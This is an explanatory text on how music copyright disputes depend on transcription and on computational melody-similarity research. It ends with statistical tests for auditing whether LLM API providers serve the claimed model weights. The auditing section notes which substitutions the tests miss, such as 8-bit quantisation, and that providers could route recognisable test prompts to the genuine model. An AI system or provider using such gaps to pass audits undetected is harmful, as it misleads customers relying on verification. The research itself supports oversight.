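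Structured Asset Sales (2025) asked the Supreme Court to review the case. It argued that the Second Circuit's reading would let Sheeran take large parts of "Let's Get It On" as long as they did not appear in the handwritten 1973 sheet music. It also argued that the 1909 Copyright Act does not address the issue and that the judges had wrongly deferred to a Copyright Office manual. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

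### Which passages make up the pattern

A lawsuit over the rhythm of reggaeton raised the possibility that a transcription described no existing song. The Jamaican producers Steely & Clevie released "Fish Market" in 1989. In 2021 Cleveland "Clevie" Browne and the estate of Wycliffe "Steely" Johnson sued, and their claims eventually covered about 1,800 songs by artists including Bad Bunny and Drake. Their complaint included a two-bar transcription of the rhythm they said they owned, and they listed seven elements: kick drum, snare, hi-hat, tambourine, synthesised tom, timbales and bass.

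Copyright does not protect a snare drum beat by itself, but it can protect an original selection and arrangement of common elements. In July 2026 Judge André Birotte Jr. of the US District Court for the Central District of California decided that a jury should hear the experts on whether the plaintiffs' combination qualified. He reversed himself on 1 September in *Cleveland Constantine Browne et al v. Rodney Sebastian Clark et al* (2026), finding that the plaintiffs had not shown that the complete pattern existed in any one work they owned. They had referred to "Fish Market", "Dem Bow" and "Pounder (Dub Mix II)" together, and they did not claim to own the composition of the third.

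Judge Birotte wrote that combining parts of several works "is an attempt to create the asserted copyrighted work through the litigation itself". At a hearing in August, the plaintiffs had said more definitely than before that the whole pattern was in "Fish Market". Birotte replied that they could not rearrange scattered pieces of a single work into a new combination either. The same objection would apply to an auditor who assembled a model's "typical behaviour" from the replies of three different models.

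McBrearty (2026), a longtime critic of the lawsuit, welcomed the decision in *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case*. He argues that nobody in Kingston in 1989 "selected" seven elements, that the plaintiffs did so much later, and that their transcription elaborates the beat into something nobody had made. He also stresses that the judge did not rule on whether the rhythm is original.

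*Judge Denies Reconsideration in Reggaeton Dembow Copyright Case* (Costa, 2026) reports that Birotte refused to change his mind again on 4 December 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that the transcription records what is in the Copyright Office deposit. The defence called it an "amalgam" and cited Browne's testimony that "Pounder (Dub Mix II)" was built from two separate sections of "Fish Market". Claims that particular songs sampled the recording can continue.

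Judge Birotte decided this part of the case on the transcription, without reaching originality or copying. His ruling is open to challenge. Whether two particular bars occur in "Fish Market" seems to be a question of fact that someone could settle by comparing the transcription with the recording, but Birotte treated the identity of the copyrighted work as a question of law. He acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit might disagree.

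### Which features are protected

Experts who agree on the notes may still disagree about which features matter. In 2015 a jury found that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The trial judge had limited the Gaye family's claim to the deposited sheet music. The family's expert described several similarities, including in a vocal phrase, the hooks, the bass line and the keyboard part. The two sides disagreed about whether some of these features were in the sheet music.

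The expert's broad description helped persuade the jury, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Williams v. Gaye* by two votes to one. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, dissenting, compared the elements one at a time and found that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm. She accused the majority of letting the family "copyright a musical style". The majority deferred to the jury instead of making a similar comparison. It did so partly because the defendants had failed to ask for judgment at the proper stage of the trial.

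The Ninth Circuit took a stricter approach in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022). The rapper Flame and two co-writers claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" copied an *ostinato*, a short repeating figure, from their song "Joyful Noise". The experts wrote the notes as scale degrees, a representation that ignores key. One form of the older figure is 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-1, and Perry's is 3-3-3-3-2-2-1-5. The first six of the eight notes match, and both figures use notes of equal length.

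A jury awarded the plaintiffs about $2.8 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with her because the six notes that the figures share form a conventional pattern. The carol "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" opens with the same seven scale degrees as the figure in "Joyful Noise". The court feared that protecting the pattern would give its owners a monopoly over basic musical material. The dispute was not mainly about transcription, since both sides could point to the same six notes.

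Courts have not applied this filter uniformly since. In March 2025 a federal judge in New York relied on the Second Circuit's Sheeran decision when she rejected a claim that Dua Lipa's "Levitating" had copied two older songs. But the Ninth Circuit revived a suit over Sam Smith and Normani's "Dancing With a Stranger". Law360's *Sam Smith Struggles To End 'Dancing With A Stranger' IP Suit* reports that the trial judge then said he was unlikely to dismiss it.

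### How short a passage can count

Two writers are more likely to use the same passage independently if it is short. Suppose, as a crude model, that each note of a melody is equally likely to repeat the last one, move up a step or move down a step. A given four-note pattern, in any key, then has a 1 in 27 (3 × 3 × 3) chance of beginning at any given position. A melody of 100 notes has 97 places where the pattern could begin, so it would contain the pattern about 3.6 times on average. A seven-note pattern has a 1 in 729 chance of beginning at any given position, and the same melody would contain it about 0.13 times on average.

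In the English case *EMI v. Papathanasiou* (1987), EMI claimed that Vangelis, whose surname was Papathanassiou, had taken the theme of "Chariots of Fire" from Stavros Logarides's "City of Violets". The resemblance centred on a four-note figure that the court called a "turn". The judge considered the turn common in music and found that Vangelis had not copied it. Isolating the turn made the similarity easy to see, but coincidence became a better explanation because the figure was so common.

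In *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), another English judge considered a hook in "Shape of You" that rises through the first four notes of a minor pentatonic scale. He thought the notes were so simple and obvious that Sheeran did not need to look for them in someone else's song, and he found that Sheeran had not copied them deliberately or subconsciously.

American courts have sometimes protected passages of only a few notes. In *Swirsky*, the Ninth Circuit refused to rule that seven notes were too few, noting that a New York court had found four notes substantial enough in 1980. Pitch is only one feature of a passage, so four notes with an unusual rhythm and harmony may be more distinctive than eight even notes from a scale.

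### What a score leaves out

Sheet music records pitch and rhythm better than timbre, swing or the sound of a voice. Critics therefore object that when courts rely on scores, they favour musicians who write their music down over those who compose by playing, singing or programming a drum machine. Marvin Gaye did not write the sheet music for "Got to Give It Up", and the transcriber's choices limited what his family could claim decades later.

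The flautist James Newton's "Choir" requires the player to sing into the flute while playing, which produces a complex sound that the written notes hardly convey. The Beastie Boys paid to sample the recording but did not license the composition. In *Newton v. Diamond*, the Ninth Circuit compared only the composition, found that the sampled passage consisted of three sung notes over a held flute note, and judged this too little to infringe. Cronin points out that the court treated Newton's minimal score as the complete musical work, even though he had deposited a cassette with the Copyright Office.

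The usual defence of the deposit copy is that it lets other songwriters find out what someone owns before they write. Because it is filed at registration, the copyright owner can't later alter it to resemble a song they want to sue over. The judges in *Skidmore* acknowledged that producing an accurate score could burden musicians who do not read music, but held that the Copyright Act of 1909 required one.

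This is a good argument against a transcription that an expert prepares for trial, but a less convincing reason to prefer a score to a recording. A released recording is also fixed, and far more songwriters will have heard "Let's Get It On" than have seen a handwritten sheet in a government file.

A different disadvantage of a recording is that it does not separate the composition from the performance. If a recording is the deposit, an expert must still decide whether a drum pattern, a vocal slide or the sound of a flute belongs to the song. The musicians gain a fuller record of what they made, but the two sides then argue over the transcription at trial, when each already knows which notes would help it win.

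## Which representations of music best predict judgments of copying?

A programmer who wants a computer to compare two songs must specify which features to keep, whereas a forensic musicologist can leave some of the reasons for a transcription unstated. Researchers in *music information retrieval*, the computational study of music, have tested many choices of features. They run a program on pairs of songs and count how often its output agrees with a court's verdict or with listeners' opinions. *Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* (2026) describes software that separates the *transformation*, which extracts one aspect of a melody such as its pitches, from the similarity measure, so a user can change the transformation and keep the same measure.

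### Pitches, intervals and contours

If a singer starts the melody C-D-E-G on F instead of C, the result is F-G-A-C. Most listeners would call it the same tune sung higher, but the two versions have different pitches at every position. Their *intervals*, the distances between successive notes, are both +2, +2, +3 in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. The melody C-D-E-A shares three of its four pitches with C-D-E-G but only two of its three intervals, because its last step is +5. All three melodies match under a *contour* encoding, which records only whether each step goes up, goes down or stays level.

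| Encoding | C-D-E-G and F-G-A-C | C-D-E-G and C-D-E-A |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Interval | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Contour | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The closest match to C-D-E-G is C-D-E-A by pitch and F-G-A-C by interval. Contour does not distinguish between these two matches, or between many other tunes, because four-note melodies have only 27 possible contours.

Comparing intervals makes the result independent of key but magnifies small differences. Changing the E in C-D-E-G to F alters one pitch out of four but two intervals out of three. A program can avoid this by moving both melodies to the same key and then comparing pitches, but someone must first decide what key each melody is in. An analyst who hears F-G-A-C as part of a song in C major will not move it, so none of its notes will match the corresponding notes in C-D-E-G, even though the two melodies have the same intervals.

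Extra notes cause a different problem. If a singer repeats the D, the melody becomes C-D-D-E-G, and only its first two positions match the original. Programs solve this with alignment, a method from genetics that inserts gaps into one sequence so that as many notes as possible line up. A common score, *percent melodic identity*, is

100 × (number of identical aligned notes) / (average length of the two melodies).

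Here four notes line up and the average length is 4.5, so the score is 89%.

### How far transcribers agree

All these encodings start from a list of notes, and people who listen to the same recording may write different lists. In 1963 four ethnomusicologists, Robert Garfias, Mieczyslaw Kolinski, George List and Willard Rhodes, independently transcribed a recording of a Hukwe man in southern Africa singing to his hunting bow, and produced four rather different scores. Stanyek, Benadon and colleagues (2014), in *Forum on Transcription*, call the published symposium a cornerstone of their field. However, it is weak evidence that transcription is unreliable, because the organiser, Nicholas England, told the four to follow their own conceptions of what a transcription should be, as he explains in the introduction to *Symposium on Transcription and Analysis* (Garfias, 1964).

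List later compared transcriptions of a Romanian carol, a Yiddish lullaby and a Thai lullaby, with two to nine people transcribing each song. He concluded that notation made by ear was reliable enough for analysis, but he did not measure how well the transcriptions agreed. Ozaki, McBride and colleagues (2021) measured agreement in *Agreement Among Human and Automated Transcriptions of Global Songs*. They asked three Japanese experts trained in Western classical music to transcribe 14-second excerpts from 32 traditional songs, and compared the order of the pitches, ignoring rhythm.

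Agreement between transcriptions depended on how pitch was encoded. On the pitches as written, median agreement corrected for chance was about zero (−0.02), because transcribers often wrote the same tune a semitone or a whole tone apart. Ozaki and colleagues then allowed shifts of up to two semitones. For 16 of the songs, they could compare their experts' joint version with one that three other experts had made earlier. The median pair shared 88% of their notes, an agreement of 0.74 after correction for chance. Even a song compared with itself would therefore usually score below 100% if different experts transcribed the two copies.

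The correction for chance matters most for simple tunes. Every pair of transcriptions of a Maya healing song was more than 90% identical, but the corrected agreement was below 0.4. The song is almost a monotone, so any two transcriptions that mostly repeat one note would agree by chance.

Ten automatic methods did much worse than the human transcribers, with less than 60% agreement and corrected scores below 0.4. *SheetSage2* (2026) describes a later program that writes separate vocal and instrumental melodies for a whole song and can notate key changes, while its predecessor wrote one melody in one key. The errors marked in the sample scores include wrong, missing and extra notes.

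People also disagree about what counts as a note. In *What is a “Note”?* (Chiba, Ozaki and Savage, 2025), Chiba and Ozaki each divided nine recordings of Japanese folk songs into notes. Their agreement ranged from 57% to 96%, depending on the recording and the way of counting. Chiba, who has sung such songs since he was four, marked more notes than Ozaki in every recording. In the most ornamented song, Ozaki usually folded the ornaments into longer notes. Chiba wrote them separately when he transcribed his own singing but tended to merge them when he transcribed other singers. People with no stake in the result can thus disagree about ornaments, as the two sides did in *Swirsky v. Carey*, and even one person can treat them inconsistently.

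### Predicting verdicts from melody

Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) tested whether melodic similarity could predict the outcomes of 20 American copyright cases, of which plaintiffs had won 7. They stored each disputed melody as MIDI, a digital format that lists notes instead of recording sound, and cut it into runs of one to four intervals. They gave each run a weight based on its rarity in a large collection of songs:

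weight = log(songs in the collection / songs that contain the run).

"Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins with a repeated note and then a leap of seven semitones. This run has a weight of 1.57, while a later run, a repeated note and then a step down of two semitones, has a weight of 0.16. A song that shared the first run would get about ten times as much credit as one that shared the second.

Pendzich and Müllensiefen put these weights into several measures, including Tversky's ratio model. One version measured how much of the plaintiff's melody, by weight, recurred in the defendant's, and another did the reverse. They concluded that the plaintiff's song was often the frame of reference. A legal reason for this, according to Müllensiefen and Cason (2012), is that a part counts as substantial in relation to the protected work.

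The best version agreed with the courts in 18 of the 20 cases, compared with 13 for always predicting that the plaintiff would lose. The 18 is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the cut-off between "infringing" and "not infringing" that worked best on these same cases and reported the most successful of several measures.

Patrick Savage and colleagues later applied percent melodic identity to the same cases and matched the judgment in 16. Their method also ignores rhythm, but it compares pitches in a common key and needs no collection of other songs. A difference of two cases is too small to show that weighted intervals are the better encoding. The two methods also use different similarity measures, so even a large difference would not have shown whether the encoding or the measure was responsible.

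### Melody, lyrics or the whole recording

Listeners can judge representations that programs handle badly. For *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (2020), Yuan, Oishi and colleagues took 17 cases about melody and prepared three versions of each disputed passage: the full recording, the melody played on a synthesised piano, and the lyrics as text. Twenty people read adapted jury instructions and decided whether the second song infringed the first. They agreed with the courts 58% of the time for recordings, 54% for melodies and 49% for lyrics. The researchers had expected the most agreement for melodies, because judges have traditionally given melody the most weight.

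The version people heard sometimes changed their opinion of a particular case. For "He's So Fine" and "My Sweet Lord", 45% of participants found infringement when they heard only the melodies, compared with 25% when they heard the recordings. The melodies were 58% identical. In an earlier experiment on two cases, Jamie Lund found that changing the tempo or instruments could alter people's verdicts even when the melodies stayed the same.

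Yuan and colleagues also tested two programs on the 17 cases. One calculated percent melodic identity, and the other, Musly, compared the recordings mainly by timbre, the colour of the sound. Each matched the courts in 12 cases, but only one of the five mismatches was the same for both, so their published scores imply opposite answers in eight cases. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that melody and timbre are interchangeable.

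In a later, larger study, *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) recruited 51 people and included disputes over lyrics, rhythm and other features as well as melody. Average agreement with the courts was 57.9% for recordings, 57.5% for melodies and 51.5% for lyrics. Courts had found no infringement in 22 of the 40 cases, so always answering "no" would have scored 55%.

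Participants were reluctant to find infringement, so their judgments did not fully reflect what they could hear. Yuan and colleagues therefore also used similarity ratings on a five-point scale and looked for the cut-off that best separated cases where courts had found infringement from cases where they had not.

| Method | Highest agreement with the courts |
|---|---|
| Listeners, full recording | 83% |
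| Percent melodic identity | 75% (30 of 40) |
| Musly | 68% (27 of 40) |

Lyrics alone predicted judgments of copying no better than chance. This is weak evidence about lyrics in general, because nearly all the participants were native Chinese speakers and most of the songs were in English.

The full recording's lead is uncertain because it amounts to about three cases, and 30 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 86%. The cut-offs were again fitted to the cases being predicted. When Yuan and colleagues used cut-offs from earlier studies, which included some of the same cases, percent melodic identity matched the court's decision in 27 or 28 cases, and Musly did in 24. In a statistical model that combined several predictors, ratings of the full recordings and percent melodic identity each added a little information that the other lacked.

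Percent melodic identity was better at predicting how similar melodies sounded than at predicting verdicts. It correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.77 when they heard only melodies and at 0.41 when they heard recordings. Musly's scores barely correlated with the ratings in either condition, although Musly had done well in earlier contests for measuring general musical similarity.

### How disagreement among listeners limits accuracy

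A program cannot agree perfectly with people who disagree with one another. Suppose each pair of songs has a majority view, and each listener independently departs from it 10% of the time. Two listeners then agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). A program that always gave the majority view would agree with a given listener on 90%, and no program could reliably do better. Arthur Flexer and Thomas Grill have argued that disagreement among raters limits the performance of music similarity programs in this way.

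This disagreement may come more from a vague question than from careless listening. *Digital Audio Processing Tools for Music Corpus Studies* (2021) lists similarity, chords and the division of a song into sections as tasks on which human annotators often disagree because they are poorly defined. Asked how similar two songs are, one person may attend to the tune and another to the beat. Telling both to judge only the tune might make them agree more and so raise the ceiling, but their answers would no longer be about the whole song.

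Averaging many ratings cancels some individual variation, which may help explain why the average rating of the full recordings predicted verdicts better than individual participants did. In *Agreement among human and automated estimates of similarity*, 62 Japanese participants rated the similarity of 30 traditional songs from around the world. The raters agreed moderately with one another, but agreement between people and programs was always low, so disagreement among raters is probably not the only reason that programs fall short.

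No one can measure the ceiling for courts in the same way, because different juries rarely decide the same case. The split decision over "Blurred Lines" and the overturned verdict over "Dark Horse" suggest that a second hearing would often produce a different outcome.

### What a verdict records

Copyright verdicts depend on more than how similar two songs are. Laroche, in *Striking Similarities*, points out that a suit over two identical songs could still fail if the plaintiff had no valid copyright or the defendant had no access to the earlier song. A program that predicted verdicts from similarity alone would get such a case wrong, even if it measured the similarity correctly.

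The labels in the Yuan and colleagues study can be misleading, because at least two of them don't record a final decision on whether the songs were similar enough. The melodies in *Swirsky v. Carey* and *Repp v. Webber* were each 45% identical, but the dataset lists the first as infringement and the second as no infringement. In *Swirsky*, the Ninth Circuit had only allowed the claim to go to a jury. In *Repp*, according to the later study, the defendants escaped liability by showing that they were unlikely to have known the plaintiff's song.

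The cases that reach a verdict also tend to be harder than most complaints, because people often drop hopeless claims and defendants who have obviously copied often settle. Accuracy on these cases therefore probably understates how well the same methods would do on a random sample of complaints. Yuan and colleagues include one exception, a Japanese dispute over two identical melodies in which the publisher admitted infringement and dismissed the songwriter.

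The researchers' transcriptions are another difficulty. For the melody versions, they usually chose the lead vocal, took the top note of any harmony, and left out vague claims about groove or style where the plaintiff had also made a specific one. A dispute over a drum pattern in an advertisement for the drug Celebrex had no melody to compare. While preparing the 17-case study, Yuan and colleagues found small errors of pitch and rhythm in the 2009 study's transcriptions, some of which covered only half of a longer passage. The results of 18 out of 20 and 16 out of 20 both came from that earlier set of cases.

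The Gaye family's claim over "Blurred Lines" was limited to sheet music, but participants in the full-audio condition heard the recordings. If their answers differ from the verdict, they may have listened badly, or they may have been answering a different question than the court. Yuan and colleagues found that the "signature phrases" of the two songs were 45% identical, which is not significantly more than expected for two random melodies from the same scales.

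### Folk songs and manufactured copies

Folk songs can be used instead of verdicts to test representations of music. Singers change a tune as they pass it on, and experts group the variants into *tune families*. *Contrasting statistical patterns in melodic and molecular evolution reveal distinctive constraints* (2026) tested whether pitch sequences alone, without rhythm, could recover these families in two large collections. A quick first step discarded pairs that seemed unlikely to match. Among the remaining pairs, a pair from the same family scored higher than a pair from different families 99% of the time in one collection and 97% in the other. However, the first step had already discarded a substantial fraction of related tunes, particularly those that had changed most.

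A high pitch score is therefore good evidence that two tunes belong to the same family, but a low score is poor evidence that they don't. Even these family labels depend on human judgments of similarity. *An approach to melodic segmentation and classification* (2025) describes 360 Dutch songs that experts had sorted into 26 families by similarity. If those experts relied mainly on pitch, a pitch encoding would have an advantage over one based on rhythm, regardless of the songs' real history.

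Another solution is to make the copies, so that their origin is certain. *MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025) made three variations of each of 1,568 songs, keeping the melody nearly intact while changing the instruments, chords, key and tempo. A neural network trained to recognise related recordings classified 97% of the test pairs correctly. One in seven of the matching pairs was a recording compared with itself, which made the test easier. The network also wrongly matched 6% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking one new song against 10,000 unrelated songs would produce about 600 false alarms.

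It is also unclear whether the network had learned to recognise melody. Twelve listeners rated the melodies of matching pairs at 4.53 out of 7 for similarity, compared with 1.90 for unrelated pairs. They also rated the matching pairs as more similar in everything other than melody, at 3.94 compared with 2.27. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network responded partly to texture. They did not report results on real disputes.

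Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Music Plagiarism Detection*, built their artificial copies by reordering sections, shifting pitches, changing note lengths or rewriting fragments with a neural network. Their program, BMM-Det, stores the differences in pitch and duration between neighbouring notes, so changes of key or speed don't affect it. This gives it an advantage on the copies made by shifting pitch. They also collected 29 real pairs, but all of them counted as plagiarism, so they can't be used to measure how often BMM-Det would wrongly flag a pair.

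An experiment that varied one feature at a time would show more directly what people listen for. In *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach*, Hwang and Hwang (2024; online January 2026) propose such an experiment but report no data. They plan to alter the melody, rhythm and chords of short piano pieces by about 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%, in 62 combinations, and ask listeners which results sound plagiarised. Every piece would use the same piano sound, so the experiment could not measure the effect of timbre.

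### Results that hold across representations

The ranking of methods changes from one set of songs to another. *SSIMuse* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores music as a *piano roll*, a grid with time along one side and pitch along the other, and measures how much the filled squares of two songs overlap. It ignores octaves and tries many shifts of key, time and speed. Ji, Wang and colleagues compared it with BMM-Det and two neural networks that turn audio into embeddings. For each melody from a real dispute, each method had to pick the matching original from a list.

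| Program | Representation | 29 melodies, 29 candidates | 18 melodies, 39 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMM-Det | Differences between notes | 24 correct | 8 correct |
| SSIMuse | Piano roll | 23 correct | 9 correct |
| MERT | Audio embedding | 16 correct | 9 correct |
| CLAP | Audio embedding | 12 correct | 5 correct |

BMM-Det found the most originals in the first set, eight more than MERT, but MERT found one more than BMM-Det in the second. All four did far better than random guessing, which would find about one original in the first set and fewer than one in the second. The test does not show whether scores or recordings are better, because Ji and colleagues produced the audio by playing the written notes with the same piano sound. The neural networks therefore received none of the original voices, instruments or production.

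Telling disputed songs from unrelated ones is easy under any representation. In the 17-case study, researchers also paired defendants' songs with randomly chosen plaintiffs' songs from other cases. Participants almost always said that these pairs did not infringe, whether they were given the recordings, the melodies or the lyrics. They had trouble only with the pairs that had actually been disputed.

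The case for ignoring key is also strong. Experts who disagree about the written pitches of a song largely agree once they can transpose the whole melody, and the melody programs that did well when tested against verdicts or real disputes all allow for transposition in some way. In the 40-case study, melodic similarity predicted verdicts better than chance, both when a program counted aligned notes and when people listened to a piano version.

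The evidence for weighting rare patterns more heavily is more limited, since it comes mainly from the 20 cases of 2009. Such weighting does fit the courts' practice of discounting material that many earlier songs contain. A program can weight intervals, pitches or rhythms this way, but it needs a suitable collection of other songs to measure rarity. A leap that is rare in pop may be common in a folk tradition, so the same two melodies could get different scores depending on the collection used.

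## How can a test tell whether a service is still running the same model?

A customer who rents a Llama model from a hosting company sees only the model's replies. To check whether the company runs the weights that Meta released, the customer can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a *two-sample problem*. To check whether the service has changed over time, the customer can compare its current replies with its earlier ones.

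A two-sample test starts by assuming that the two distributions are the same. It calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%, the tester rejects the assumption. The level limits the rate of false alarms. The test's *power*, the probability that it detects a difference that exists, depends on the size of the difference, the number of replies and the features the test compares.

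Whole replies are hard to compare because so many are possible. Gao and colleagues calculate that, with 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens, Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 5 × 10^256 prompt-reply combinations.

### How a kernel chooses the features

Gao and colleagues used a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which can give credit for partial matches. It requires a *kernel*, *k*, which is a rule that scores how alike two replies to the same prompt are. Let *y* and *y*′ be two independent replies from the reference model P, and *z* and *z*′ two from the service Q. Then

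MMD(P, Q) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E stands for the average over many draws. The first two terms measure how alike the replies are within each model, and the third how alike they are across the two. If the models are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. In a sample it will rarely be exactly 0, so the tester compares it with the values that come from pairs of batches drawn from the reference model alone.

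The MMD also equals the squared distance between the two models' average features, and the kernel determines what those features are. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing a representation. Take the three models from the earlier example about the capital of France:

| Model | "Paris" | "It is Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

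If the kernel gives 1 to identical texts and 0 to all others, the MMD between P and Q is 0.38 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.32. If it instead gives 1 to any two replies that name the same city, the MMD is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.

But the MMD between P and R rises from 0.015 for texts to 0.02 for cities. Unlike total variation distance, the MMD can rise when a rule merges replies, because it squares each difference before adding it. R gives both Paris replies slightly less often than P does, and these two small differences count for more once the kernel combines them.

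### What each kernel can detect

For programming problems, a kernel might record only whether the code passes its tests. The MMD then detects only differences in accuracy. Gao and colleagues found two versions of Llama-3.1 8B that both solved fewer than 10% of the programming problems. One wrote plausible but incorrect code, and the other wrote nonsense. A pass/fail kernel would barely distinguish them.

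The exact-match kernel can detect any difference given enough replies, but long texts seldom repeat, so a small sample contains almost no matches to count.

Gao and colleagues preferred a *Hamming* kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. It treats partly matching replies as partly similar, but it ignores which tokens occur together. Suppose one model says "red square" or "blue circle", half the time each, and another says "red circle" or "blue square", also half the time each. They never give the same reply, yet their Hamming MMD is 0 because the two models use each word equally often in each position.

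To compare the kernels, Gao and colleagues altered five models in several ways. They stored the weights with fewer bits per number, which is called *quantisation*, or added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that software can later recognise. The models continued 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. These are the detection rates for Llama-3 8B at the 5% level:

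| Alteration | Exact match, tokens | Hamming, tokens | Hamming, characters | Hamming, characters, 50 replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 4% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 4% | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 5% | 93% | 38% | 100% |

The exact-match test did no better than chance here, but it detected 4-bit weights 77% of the time on programming problems, which have fewer sensible replies.

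No kernel was best at detecting every alteration. The test using the Hamming kernel had little power to detect 16-bit weights, which are close to the 32-bit originals. Its power rose slowly as the number of replies grew, while other tests eventually detected the change every time.

The test's loss of power when it compares characters instead of tokens matters because many services return only finished text. Converting tokens to text loses very little information, so the models remain about as different as before. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of power to the much larger number of possible strings. Alignment probably contributes too, because replacing one token with another leaves the later tokens in place, but a word that is one letter longer shifts every later character.

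### Eleven flagged services and twenty that passed

Gao and colleagues then used the character version to audit the 31 Llama services. They flagged a service only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Of the 11 they flagged, Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity ran four each, Groq two and Fireworks one.

A flag did not always mean worse answers. On 20 programming problems, the 32-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B averaged 67% accuracy. The test flagged both Fireworks, which scored 68%, and Groq, which scored 26%. The 16-bit version scored only 39%, although the audit accepted it as genuine. A customer who cares about working code would therefore also want to measure accuracy.

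The p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is, because it also depends on the number of replies. If one model names Paris 80% of the time and another 70%, about 290 replies from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. About 25,000 replies from each give the same chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 81%. The p-value could be equally small in both cases, although few customers would notice the smaller difference.

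The MMD itself is a better guide to how much two models differ. The MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the released weights was about as large as the one between those weights and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But it correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on the programming problems, and it did not show which model was better.

The 20 services that passed may not have been running the released weights. Gao and colleagues also ran the full audit on versions they had altered. It always flagged Llama-3 70B with 8-bit weights but almost never flagged Llama-3 8B with 8-bit weights, so a company could have quantised the smaller model to 8 bits and passed. A pass may only mean that the test had too little power to detect a difference. Evidence that two models are close enough requires an equivalence test, which starts from a stated limit on the acceptable difference.

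### Ranking a reply among the model's own

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, give each reply a single score instead of comparing texts position by position. For each of 100 prompts, they take one reply from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. To score a reply, they find where the trusted copy ranks each of its tokens among all possible next tokens, then average the logarithms of those ranks. A reply made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and lower-ranked tokens raise the score.

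If the service runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among those of the 100 others. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly. Too many near the top would mean the service chooses more surprising words than the model would. Two different models could still produce the same spread of scores, because the test reduces each reply to a single number.

Zhu and colleagues simulated services that used a quantised model for between 0% and 100% of their replies, and averaged the detection rate over that range. False alarms alone would produce an average of about 0.05.

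| Quantised version | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit weights, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. The rank test also works with ordinary user requests, which is an advantage because a dishonest company could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

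In a check of real services, the Hamming test rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face every time, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues traced the gap to a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%. The test had detected a real difference in the text, but one that hardly any reader would notice.

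### One-word answers

Short answers avoid the problem that long texts never repeat. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for short answers such as a random number, a colour or a city, using ten kinds of request in four languages. The models tended strongly towards particular answers. Asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

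Bruckner split each model's answers in half and measured the distance between pairs of halves, some from the same model and some from different models. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of same-model pairs and wrongly accepted 7.3% of different-model pairs. With only eight of the 40 prompts, both error rates were 10.6%.

An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing a service of substituting models if substitution is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services run a different model from the one they advertise. The test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the 950 that run the advertised model, so 60% of its flags would be wrong.

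Honest services are also harder to recognise when different companies host the same model. Bruckner's AUC, the probability that a pair of different models is further apart than a matching pair, fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the two sets of answers came from different hosts. In ten of 34 comparisons between hosts of the same model, the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Bruckner says these hosts differ more than two distinct models typically do, but this overstates the result, because 95% of the pairs of different models also exceeded that cut-off. He acknowledges that updated weights or disclosed quantisation could explain such gaps.

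Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use just five prompts, each with a fixed list of possible answers. They collect 50 answers to each prompt and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model. This gives five p-values, *p*₁ to *p*₅, which they combine by averaging

tan[π(½ − *pⱼ*)].

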